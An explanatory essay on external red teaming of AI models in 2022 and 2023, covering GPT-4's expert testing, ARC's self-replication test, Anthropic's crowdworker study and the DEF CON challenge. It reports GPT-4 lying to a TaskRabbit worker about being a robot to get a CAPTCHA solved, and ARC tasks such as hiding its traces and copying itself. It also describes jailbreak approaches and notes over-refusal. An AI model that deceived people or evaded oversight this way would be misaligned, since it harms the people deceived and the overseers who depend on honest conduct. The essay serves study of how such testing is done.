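# External red teaming of frontier AI models in 2022 and 2023: substantive testing or reputational exercise

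## What external red teaming was, and how to tell a test from a reputational exercise

External red teaming of an AI model is adversarial testing by people outside the company that built it. The company usually invites them, often before it releases the model, and asks them to make the model produce harmful output, such as weapon-making advice, a racist joke or a convincing phishing email. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, ran several such exercises on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of these were large language models, which produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt).

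The companies then publicly cited the testing as evidence of care. Critics answered that the exercises had no defined target and covered few of the harms that mattered, and that nobody had to act on the results. Some called them security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Defenders point to the hazards that outsiders found and the changes that developers made afterwards. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parts of the exercise. For example, a test can find something alarming without changing the release date.

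### Where the term comes from

A military red team was a group from one's own side, ordered to think and fight like the enemy so that it could find the holes in a plan before the enemy did. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) follows the writer Micah Zenko in tracing the idea to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church established the Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy, but Gillespie and colleagues attribute it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises during the Cold War. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative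 AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

Computer security adopted the practice. Majumdar and colleagues write that in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Security professionals came to distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for ways into a particular system. A red team in the strict sense examines the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, and may conclude that the weak point is a careless helpdesk rather than the software.

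*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the military history of red teaming alongside the partly separate history of inviting outsiders to test systems. In the 1980s companies and governments treated hackers as criminals. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying them to report flaws, through bug bounties. Web companies had by then moved to fast release cycles and cut back their testing before launch, so outside scrutiny grew partly as a replacement for internal scrutiny. It is reasonable to worry about the same substitution when an AI company advertises its outside testers.

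AI developers narrowed what red teaming examines and widened what counts as a flaw. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and extended its remit from security holes to offensive or false content. In 2020, a group of researchers led by OpenAI defined red teaming as a search for flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 (since rescinded) left out plans and organisations. Its definition covered flaws in "an AI system", with "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the examples. In most of the exercises of 2022 and 2023, people typed prompts into a model and recorded the bad answers.

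In its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that it used the term "red teaming" "informally". (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) OpenAI applied the term to everything it had asked its outside experts to do, which included red teaming proper but also stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual inputs that make a system fail, without assuming an attacker. In a footnote, OpenAI added that it was working towards clearer terms, especially "to avoid false assurances", but would keep "red teaming" for simplicity and because it had used the term with its collaborators. Later that year, in its *GPTV System Card*, on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI described its internal work as stress-testing but still used "red-teaming" for the external experts' work, which is the part most likely to reassure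 a reader.

Some security professionals resent the borrowing of their term. One told Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, that much AI "red-teaming" was ordinary checking that ought to happen before any release, whereas "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered." By contrast, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 position paper, treats AI red teaming as a specialised practice that grew out of cyber red teaming. It recommends that AI teams adopt established cyber practices and test the non-AI parts of a system too.

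Developers also had a practical reason to rely on red teaming. A language model accepts any sentence and can return almost anything, so a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a score) captures only a little of its behaviour. The developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model through the same channel, so anyone able to use it can also attack it. A safety specialist in industry told Singh and colleagues that, for want of good alternatives, "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". The loose use of the word therefore doesn't show that the work was empty, but readers can learn almost nothing from the word alone about what a company did.

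### The exercises of 2022 and 2023

Seven exercises carry most of the argument. The dates for DALL-E 2 and for the exercises outside OpenAI come from Singh and colleagues.

- April 2022: OpenAI published an assessment of DALL-E 2, its image generator, which experts had probed for risks such as bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit content.
- August 2022: Anthropic reported on a study in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly.
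- From August 2022: OpenAI recruited outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe GPT-4 ahead of its release in March 2023.
- Before that release: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help.
- July 2023: Anthropic described its "frontier threats" work on national-security risks, such as help with biological weapons.
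- August 2023: at DEF CON, a hacker conference, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers in a public competition.
- 2023: outside experts tested GPT-4 with vision, the version that accepts images.

These seven examples overlap and differ in kind. ARC's test was part of OpenAI's larger exercise on GPT-4. The crowdworkers were outsiders only in that they were not Anthropic staff, and they brought no special expertise. Three outside groups, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, ran the DEF CON event, with the developers as partners. Google DeepMind's automated red teaming of February 2022 does not count as external red teaming, since a language model wrote the test prompts.

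OpenAI refers to two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions but had only minimal safety mitigations, and GPT-4-launch is the version OpenAI released. OpenAI often compares them by showing a dangerous answer from GPT-4-early and a refusal from GPT-4-launch, so readers need to keep track of which version a finding concerns.

### Six questions to ask of an exercise

Feffer and colleagues, who judged that sweeping appeals to red teaming "verge on security theater", also wrote a set of questions for people planning such exercises. The six questions here overlap with theirs but are for judging how much a finished exercise was worth and to whom.

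1. Was there a stated threat model? A threat model is a statement of who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. "A lone amateur with a chatbot, a search engine and no laboratory who wants to make a poison" is the beginning of one. "Harmful outputs" is not. The difference matters most when testers find nothing, because without a threat model nobody can say what it was that failed to turn up.

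2. Could the testers reach the relevant hazards? Skill, time, tools and access all limit what a tester can see. Someone who cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of their own) learns little about what an attacker who can fine-tune it would get. Coverage is the share of relevant harms, users, languages and conditions of use that a test reaches. Nobody can measure it exactly for a general-purpose model, but large gaps are often easy to spot.

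3. Did they find anything new? If outsiders only rediscover what the developer's staff already knew, the exercise has added some confirmation and a list of names. A finding can be new without being a surprise, though. Chemists may turn a vague suspicion that a model helps with dangerous compounds into a specific account of where it helps and where it gets things wrong.

4. Did the developer change something because of it? A mitigation is a change to a model, product or policy meant to reduce a risk. Refusal training, which rewards a model for declining specified kinds of request, is a typical one. Majumdar and colleagues make this the dividing line: without a loop from findings to fixes, they argue, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect an organisation to fix everything its red team reports. The awkward word in the question is "because". OpenAI was also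 running its own tests and drawing on data from the use of earlier models, so a change that came after the outside testing need not have come from it.

5. Could a bad result affect release? A binding consequence is a rule fixed in advance under which a test result delays, restricts or stops a release. A company with no such rule may still decide to wait, and a delay of that kind counts for something, but outsiders cannot rely on it beforehand. The question bank of Feffer and colleagues comes near this point when it has planners name a threshold of acceptable risk. It contains no question about whether crossing the threshold would hold the model back.

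6. Could outsiders check the account? They would need to know which version the testers used, what they tried and what came back, and the testers would have to be free to disagree in public. Full publication is sometimes a bad idea, since a working recipe for a weapon does not become safer by appearing in an appendix. A trusted third party could still read what the public should not.

A defender of the developers could object, with some justification, that the questions about release and outside checking hold red teaming to the standard of a different activity. A military or corporate red team traditionally reports in private to the organisation that commissioned it, has no veto and publishes nothing. In an older security paper cited by Feffer and colleagues, Wood and Duggan insist that red teaming "is not an audit" and warn that people who mistake it for one may share less about their weak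 points. By the traditional standard, OpenAI's testers could do their job well without any power over the launch.

But the objection only protects a company that keeps its testing to itself. Once a developer offers the testing to customers, regulators and the public as a reason for trust, it is treating a private diagnostic as an inspection, so it is fair to ask what an inspector would ask. The six answers do not add up to a score because they address two separate matters. The answers about findings and changes mostly help show whether the developer learned something, while those about release and checking help show how far the testing could reassure anyone else. The threat model and the coverage matter for both.

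### Why a reputational exercise can still be a real test

A company's motives are a poor way to tell a test from a reputational exercise, because they are hard to observe from outside and a company that wants to look good often has reason to find problems too. Gillespie and colleagues describe developers who champion red teaming as proof of public responsibility and advertise it at launch to ease the fears of the public, governments and investors. They add that the first company to "tame" its products could capture the market, because business customers want chatbots that do not invent facts or insult people. (All four authors work at Microsoft, which has its own red team; they say that their essay uses no internal information.) A company that fears bad headlines has an excellent reason to find the embarrassing answer before a journalist does, and the testers it hires for that purpose can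 teach it something true about its model.

Even a developer that sincerely wants to test its model will learn very little if it gives the wrong experts two days with the wrong version.

Concern for image distorts the choice of what to test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy, and sidelines structural harms such as how a model treats speakers of marginalised dialects. Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in social media, where platforms discovered many of their moderation problems through user complaints and critical press coverage. A company that tests for the sake of its image would probably do better on slurs and bomb recipes, which are easy to show in a screenshot, than on harms that build up slowly among people its staff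 seldom meet.

A company's interest in looking careful can also conflict with safety when testers find a problem late. If they find it early, it is easy to fix, and describing the fix in the system card helps the company's image. If they find it a week before a launch that customers and investors are expecting, the company has to choose between keeping the schedule and fully addressing the problem. A partial fix and a promise of further research may be enough to make it look careful.

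## What the testers were asked to look for

A developer that brings in outside testers has to give them a brief that says what to look for. Critics' most basic complaint about the exercises of 2022 and 2023 is that the briefs were so vague that finding no problems meant little. Comparing the briefs with a complete threat model helps in judging this complaint.

### A threat model written out

Phishing is fraud by message. The sender poses as a bank, a colleague or an IT department so that the reader will hand over a password or open an infected file. A hypothetical threat model for it might look like this:

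- Actor: one fraudster who cannot program and writes poor English.
- Goal: to collect working passwords from the staff of mid-sized companies.
- Resources: an ordinary paid account with the chatbot, a few hundred dollars, two weeks, and whatever the companies and their staff have put online. The fraudster cannot retrain the model.
- Harm: stolen accounts and the losses that follow, counted only where they exceed what the same person could manage with a search engine and copied templates.
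- Threshold of acceptable risk: the model may raise the number of employees fooled per day of work by no more than half. Above that, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the test.

Most of the test design follows from these five lines. The testers need an ordinary account and the same two weeks. Half of them should work without the model, to show how much it added. Someone then has to test whether people fall for the emails, perhaps at a company that has agreed to a trial, because a tester's opinion that an email looks convincing is weak evidence that anyone would click on it. In their question bank, Feffer and colleagues similarly ask planners why they chose this weakness over others, what they will compare the results with, and whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

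A good result on this test would still leave many risks untested, such as a gang that fine-tunes its own model, phone calls in a cloned voice, or phishing in Polish. But everyone could see these gaps, and the developer could write further threat models for whichever seemed worth the money.

The threshold is the hardest line to write. Any number, including half, is somewhat arbitrary, and critics can later hold a published one against the developer. But without a threshold, somebody has to decide how bad is too bad when they already know the model's results and the launch date.

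### The brief for GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI approached researchers and industry professionals in thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose the fields partly because earlier models had shown problems there and partly because users were taking more interest in them. It began with a guess at which areas were riskiest, had the experts test those, and adjusted as it went. It ran further rounds as it added safeguards.

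Listing subjects is a sensible way to explore something unfamiliar, but it doesn't specify who the attacker is. "Cybersecurity" covers both a teenager defacing a school website and a military unit attacking a power grid. OpenAI may have given individual experts more specific instructions than it published. Where it did not, each expert had to supply the threat model, so the choice of experts largely determined which questions were asked. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it wrote that its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

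OpenAI's testers examined whether GPT-4 improved on existing tools for phishing tasks such as identifying targets and spearphishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. The comparison is a strength of the question. The testers reported that GPT-4 struggled to list targets or to work recent information into a message, but wrote realistic messages once it had background knowledge about the target. One tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees.

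Of the five lines above, OpenAI's account covers the harm and something to measure it against, but doesn't specify a fraudster, a budget or a threshold. This makes the finding hard to use. A criminal who already knows a lot about the target might have been able to write the email anyway, which would make the finding fairly unremarkable. But the criminal might instead have good research and bad English, and the finding would then be alarming because the model supplies the skill they lack.

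In the weapons testing, OpenAI came closer to naming an actor. It wanted to know whether its models could give "proliferators", meaning states or other groups seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, the information they need. OpenAI narrowed this down only when it reported the results, to individuals and non-state groups without scientific training, who it thought had the most to gain. The exercise therefore produced part of a threat model as a finding, which is useful if someone then runs a second test against it. OpenAI added that the testing was not meant to assess how likely anyone was to use the model for proliferation.

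### How common vague briefs were

GPT-4 was not unusual in this. The broadest survey of the period is the one by Feffer and colleagues, who looked at six exercises and 104 research papers. The six were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on an earlier model called Gopher, Anthropic's on two generations of its Claude models, and the public competition at DEF CON. They organised their analysis around five groups of questions:

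- What did the organisers mean by red teaming, and what would have counted as success?
- Which model did they test, and at what stage of its life?
- What was the threat model, and which risks might the exercise have missed?
- Who did the testing, and with what time, computing power and access?
- What came out of it, in published findings and in fixes?

Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common among the six exercises than fairly specific ones, such as Anthropic's work on national security. Feffer and colleagues found the exercises by searching for public reports and news stories, and they warn that companies do not disclose everything. Some of the briefs may therefore have been better than these sources suggest.

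They sorted the harms studied in the papers by whether people agree on them. They call a risk such as hate speech "dissentive" because people may disagree about its definition and about how dangerous it is. A "consentive" risk, such as leaked private information, is one they think a properly working model should not produce in any context. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only dissentive risks, 19 only consentive ones, 14 both, and 2 neither.

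A brief that asks testers to look for disputed harms leaves its threat model incomplete, because it doesn't settle what counts as harm. Two testers can read the same joke and disagree about whether they have found a flaw, so the number of flaws they report depends partly on their taste. Feffer and colleagues also complain that the attention to disputed harms has made models overcautious, citing work in which a model would not help with buying a can of Coke.

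The figure of 69 is weaker evidence about developers' briefs than it might appear, because it describes what researchers chose to study. Many of the papers concern jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers who ask a model how to build a bomb often just want to see whether it will refuse. Feffer and colleagues note that the question has become a default test because developers insist that their models should refuse it, so an answer shows that the safeguard failed.

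The sorting of borderline cases is also debatable. Phishing material counts as consentive, on the grounds that it is never acceptable, yet many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training. The researchers do say there is a spectrum between the two types. The six exercises are better evidence of what developers asked for, though six is a small sample.

The papers also differed in what they assumed an attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts. In others, the attacker could corrupt the training data, or had enough computing power to search automatically for strings of characters that break the safeguards. A model might be quite safe against typed prompts but defenseless against an automated search, so readers who see only that it "withstood red teaming" cannot tell which kind of attacker it was tested against.

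### The Alignment Research Center's test

One part of the GPT-4 exercise was much more specific. OpenAI was worried about power-seeking, so it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources unaided. The concern was that a capable system that plans ahead might try to gather resources and avoid interruption whatever its goal, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. OpenAI described the risk as speculative.

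A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it act. The program repeatedly ran code the model wrote and returned the output, and the model then decided what to do next. GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to see whether this system, given a rented cloud server, a small amount of money and access to a language model, could make more money, launch more copies of itself and become harder to disable.

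ARC broke this down into several types of task. Some were technical, such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server or hiding the program's traces on the current one. Another was planning, which included finding weak points in the program's own situation. The rest depended on other people, and included a phishing attack on a particular individual and hiring people for simple jobs through websites such as TaskRabbit.

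OpenAI published one example of the last type, which became the best-known episode of the exercise. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

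Overall, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as a way to establish lower bounds on what a system can do. If GPT-4 deceives a worker once, it can do so at least sometimes, whatever later tests find. If it fails at a task, the test shows only that this version did not manage it with these tools and this much effort from the testers. Somebody with a better program around the same model might still succeed.

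The limits that OpenAI stated make the gap wider. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and training it on the particular tasks might have improved its performance. ARC also never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI said these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions. In the document that accompanied the release, it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge this risk in GPT-4-launch. The candour is welcome, but it means that, by OpenAI's own account, nobody had reliably judged the risk when the product went on sale.

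Even so, the test covered the five lines of the phishing example much better than the rest of the exercise did. The actor was the model itself, running inside a simple program. Its resources were a cloud account and a little money, and its goal was to copy itself and gather more resources. The threshold is again missing, since OpenAI's account gives neither the number of attempts nor the score that would have been alarming. But because the question and the set-up were so clear, OpenAI could say fairly exactly what the test had failed to settle. That is much harder to do for "economics" or "fairness", where nobody has said what a complete test would involve.

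The best-specified test concerned the most speculative risk, which is slightly odd. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that human misuse may be easier to evaluate than AI systems acting autonomously against their makers' intentions, and that evaluating the latter may prove intractable. On that view, the phishing test should have been the better specified one. The most likely explanation is that ARC was an organisation with its own research question, whereas OpenAI approached most of the other experts for their knowledge of a field.

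In December 2023 the same evaluation team, by then named METR, continued this work in a separate report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The report widened the subject to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes the ability to cope with new challenges in the wild, and suggested that measuring these capabilities could guide decisions about security and monitoring. It does not fill the gaps in the test before GPT-4's release, but it shows that a specific brief can grow into a research programme that other people can criticise and improve.

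### The case for an open brief

None of this shows that developers should have given every tester a threat model. A threat model lists risks somebody has already thought of, and the standard reason for inviting outsiders is that they think of others. In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warn that a model may wrongly appear not to discriminate if nobody tells the red team to look for discrimination. They also warn that if the instructions are too prescriptive, the team considers only risks the developer had already anticipated.

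The open brief led to some useful discoveries. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that testers discovered GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text using schemes such as Base64, which rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then built further evaluations to see whether one model could encrypt a text and another recover it. A year later, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which few planners would probably have thought to test for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues were describing their own company's programme, so they had reason to pick good examples. Feffer and colleagues, who had no such reason, also found that in all six of their cases red teaming turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic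 methods seemed to have missed.

But an open brief does not guarantee variety. Feffer and colleagues note that developers often choose broad aims in the hope that testers will spread out, but that testers with little time tend to concentrate on the same things. In Anthropic's study, some crowdworkers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, as one would expect when people are given half an hour and asked to elicit bad behaviour. None of the six exercises combined a large crowd with open instructions and generous resources, so nobody knows how well an open brief would work under those conditions.

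The more serious weakness of an open brief is that it doesn't define when testing is complete. In the phishing example, testing is complete when the testers have used up the fraudster's two weeks and someone has counted the passwords. Testers looking for anything harmful stop when the money runs out or the launch date arrives. Fazelpour and colleagues say red teaming requires standards that people can easily dispute, including a reasonable timeframe for a failed attack. If testers have found nothing new for a week, they may have found all the problems or just run out of ideas, and the results look the same in both cases.

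A specific brief is never complete either, since finishing the phishing test doesn't cover threat models that nobody wrote down. No exercise of either kind can therefore show that a general-purpose model is safe. But a specific test can answer one question well enough to support a claim such as "this model gives an unskilled fraudster little extra help", which no amount of open exploration can do.

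The two kinds of brief work best in sequence. Testers with an open brief find something unexpected, somebody turns it into a precise question, and a second group tests that question properly. OpenAI's rounds of testing on GPT-4 roughly followed this sequence, and the encryption finding went through the first steps. The critics are right to object when a developer stops after the open round and presents the result as though it had answered a precise question, but their case is weaker if they mean that open exploration is not testing at all.

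### How specific briefs have become since

By November 2024 OpenAI had described a more demanding method, at least on paper. According to Ahmad and colleagues, each area of testing should ideally come with motivating questions or hypotheses of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Exploratory testers still get open instructions, while more structured testing may use threat models set in advance and a fixed format for findings. The question covers the harm, the victim and the actor, which makes it much more specific than a list of fields, but it leaves out the actor's resources and how much risk is acceptable.

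The paper's appendix gives illustrative sample questions for sixteen areas, which red teamers are expected to help shape. The cybersecurity questions include whether the model creates spearphishing risks, and where its abilities meaningfully change the speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or required expertise of an attack. This is a clear improvement because a tester could design a comparison around any one of those five quantities, though the tester must still decide who the attacker is. The only question on autonomous replication is whether any properties of the model might demonstrate that ability, which is less precise than the question ARC asked before GPT-4's release.

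OpenAI's published accounts of its testing changed less than its method. The *GPT-4o System Card*, also from 2024, again describes the testers' work by categories of content, such as violence, self-harm, disinformation and bias, and gives a long list of the testers' fields. OpenAI may have used much more specific threat models internally, as its method paper recommends for structured testing, but readers of the system card would have had trouble telling.

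Who writes the brief matters as well as how specific it is. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally set the first priorities, since they know the model and see the early results, and that outsiders then refine or broaden the list. This is practical, but it lets the company decide which questions get asked first and probably which get the most time. Fazelpour and colleagues object in principle, arguing that loosely defined tests give companies control over the means by which others hold them to account. They want the choice of targets to be transparent and, at least in some cases, open to democratic input.

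By 2025 some critics were asking for broader threat models. Majumdar and colleagues complain that testing concentrates on the model and neglects the product, the users and the surrounding software. They want threat models to cover how an attacker could exploit these parts in combination, including groups of AI agents that work together. For phishing, testers would ask whether the chatbot can send email, how many accounts one person can open, and whether anyone would notice four thousand similar messages in an afternoon. A model that writes excellent phishing emails may be less dangerous in a product that catches the sender on the first day than a mediocre model in a product with no monitoring.

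Majumdar and colleagues also want the people planning a system to state, before anyone builds it, what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". This is close to the missing threshold, but set when it is easiest to write down, because nobody has yet spent anything on the model. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI accept part of this argument. They conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", which would mean that someone other than the developer sets the hardest part of the threat model.

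## Who tested, for how long, and what went untested

Once OpenAI had set the brief for red teaming GPT-4, the result depended on the people it had recruited. They are fairly well documented, because OpenAI named most of them and a journalist interviewed some.

### The GPT-4 team

OpenAI thanked 41 of its more than 50 outside experts by name in the system card and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model. Murgia (2023), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s red team*, lists fourteen of them that the newspaper interviewed. They included a computational chemist, a specialist in online hate speech, a community college English teacher who was looking at learning loss, and Nathan Labenz, co-founder of a video-editing startup. Ten of the fourteen worked at least partly in the United States, and two came from the same research institute in Valencia. Boru Gollo, a lawyer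 in Nairobi, was the only African on the whole team.

OpenAI acknowledged this tilt. It wrote that it had chosen people for their research or experience in particular risk areas, which favoured those with higher degrees or industry jobs, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and how they "probed politics, values, and the default behavior of the model". It defined expertise broadly, counting lived experience as well as professional knowledge, but a company that looks for people with a record in AI risk will tend to find them at American and British institutions.

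Murgia reported that the testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Feffer and colleagues found that developers usually disclosed the cost of crowdsourced testing but not of expert testing, so the newspaper's figures are unusually helpful.

If 50 people worked 10 to 40 hours each, the total is 500 to 2,000 hours, which would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at $100 an hour. These totals only illustrate the scale, and the true ones could be well outside these ranges, because the figures come from interviews with a subset of the team, the team was somewhat larger than 50, and the work of OpenAI's own staff is left out. The upper estimate is about what one full-time employee works in a year. Divided evenly among the thirteen fields that OpenAI listed, the hours come to about 40 to 150 for each.

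OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. Six months did elapse, but an outside expert who worked 40 hours over that period averaged about an hour and a half a week, which is less than the public descriptions might suggest.

Secrecy may have kept the exercise small, because each additional tester could have leaked an unreleased product. Few suitable people may have had time to take part. Money was probably not the reason, since even $200,000 would have been a minor expense for a company with Microsoft's backing.

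### What the experts did not reach

The most basic gap is that outsiders did not test the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI says that the experts had access to GPT-4-early and other early versions, and to precursors of GPT-4-launch that had some of the safeguards. It describes its adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch itself, on 10 March 2023, as internal. The Alignment Research Center did not have access to the final version either. The versions that outsiders tested were close to the product, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how close.

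Language was another gap, though some testers worked outside English, including Roya Pakzad, who wrote prompts in Farsi. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had designed, built and tested its mitigations mostly in English and from a "US-centric point of view". It had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages, but it had not tested this robustly, and it expected mistakes, such as treating harmless text from another culture as hateful. Security researchers worry more about the opposite mistake, where a safeguard misses a dangerous request because of the language it is written in. The survey by Feffer and colleagues cites several 2023 papers on attacking models with ciphers or languages that have little training data.

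OpenAI's tests for bias focused on harms of representation, meaning how the model portrays groups of people, rather than on allocative harms, such as unfair decisions about who gets a job or a loan. OpenAI prohibited some of the uses where allocative harm would be worst, such as high-risk government decisions, and said that other decisions about opportunities or resources would need careful evaluation across different groups. It left much of that evaluation to its customers.

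Testing before a launch cannot reproduce what happens after it, because a tester with a list of bad requests is a poor substitute for several million people who want help with anything from homework or a divorce to minor fraud. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help with crime, told Murgia that things behave differently once they are used in a real environment, and argued for a public ledger of incidents.

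### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's study used many more people, with much less expertise. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In each task, a worker held five conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer and produced data for training a second model to score how harmful a reply was. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task.

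The workers made 38,961 attacks, enough for comparisons that a few dozen experts could hardly make. Anthropic tested three sizes of model, each in four versions, without telling the workers which one they had. Each combination received more than 1,100 attacks. The versions trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no clear trend with size. The hardest version to attack generated sixteen replies each time and showed only the two that scored as least harmful, although the researchers thought it was hard to attack partly because it was evasive.

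Coverage was much weaker than the total suggests. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some used a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter for some group, and then changed the group and the letter. Feffer and colleagues blame time limits of about 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdsourced testers, though the 30-minute figure seems to come from Ganguli and colleagues' estimate that workers could finish at least two tasks in an hour. Ganguli and colleagues instead blame the pay. Workers who earn a fixed amount per task make more money by finishing quickly, so a longer time limit would not help much if pay is the cause.

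The workers also missed things Anthropic knew about. None of them asked the models for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code. A crowd with more programmers might have done so. The instructions could also have mentioned it, but the researchers had kept them open-ended to encourage creativity. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only one was Hispanic.

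It was unclear what counted as a successful attack. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but when three reviewers read a sample of 1,000 transcripts, their ratings and the original worker's agreed only weakly. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to yes or no.

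### The DEF CON event

The DEF CON competition of August 2023 spread testing even more thinly. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints part of the organisers' report, lists 2,244 participants, eight models and more than 17,000 conversations over two and a half days. The 21 topics ranged from hacking to misinformation and human rights. An earlier press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, names the eight developers, who included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each contestant had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Anyone who tried them all had, on average, less than two and a half minutes for each.

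If everyone used the full 50 minutes, the event amounted to about 1,900 hours of testing, close to the upper estimate for the GPT-4 team. But 40 hours of testing by one biologist is very different from 50 minutes each by 48 passers-by, even though the total time is the same.

The contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports from the organisers' findings that 76% of attempts to produce faulty maths succeeded, as did 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. The chatbots were easy to lead into error but rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. These percentages are not failure rates for the models, because there were only about a sixth as many submissions as conversations, and people presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked.

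It is also hard to tell which models the results describe, because the organisers left the developers' names off the data. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection around them. Customers could therefore learn nothing from the results about a particular chatbot. Cohere and Google, two of the developers, had staff among the report's authors, and all the partners saw the report in advance, though the authors say they did their analysis independently.

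The event served its other purposes better. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, credit it with moving red teaming from focused attacks by professionals towards modelling how the public behaves, including people whose innocent questions lead to harm. (Blili-Hamelin worked with one of the event's community partners.) The organisers found, for example, that a user who mentions personal preferences or speaks with authority can unintentionally lead a model to agree with something false. A specialist in nerve agents would be unlikely to notice that. But Singh and colleagues wrote that it was too early to tell whether the data was useful for holding companies to account.

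### Why finding nothing proves little

If testers try a model 1,000 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of how people will use the model.

If a model fails on any one use with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible after n trials without a failure, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

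For 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people then use the model a million times, anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures would be consistent with the test. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million trials without a failure. At ten conversations an hour, roughly the pace of Anthropic's crowdworkers, that would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working full time for a year.

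Whether 3,000 failures matter depends on how harmful they are. A 0.3% failure rate might be acceptable for rude jokes, but even one set of usable instructions for a weapon could be too many.

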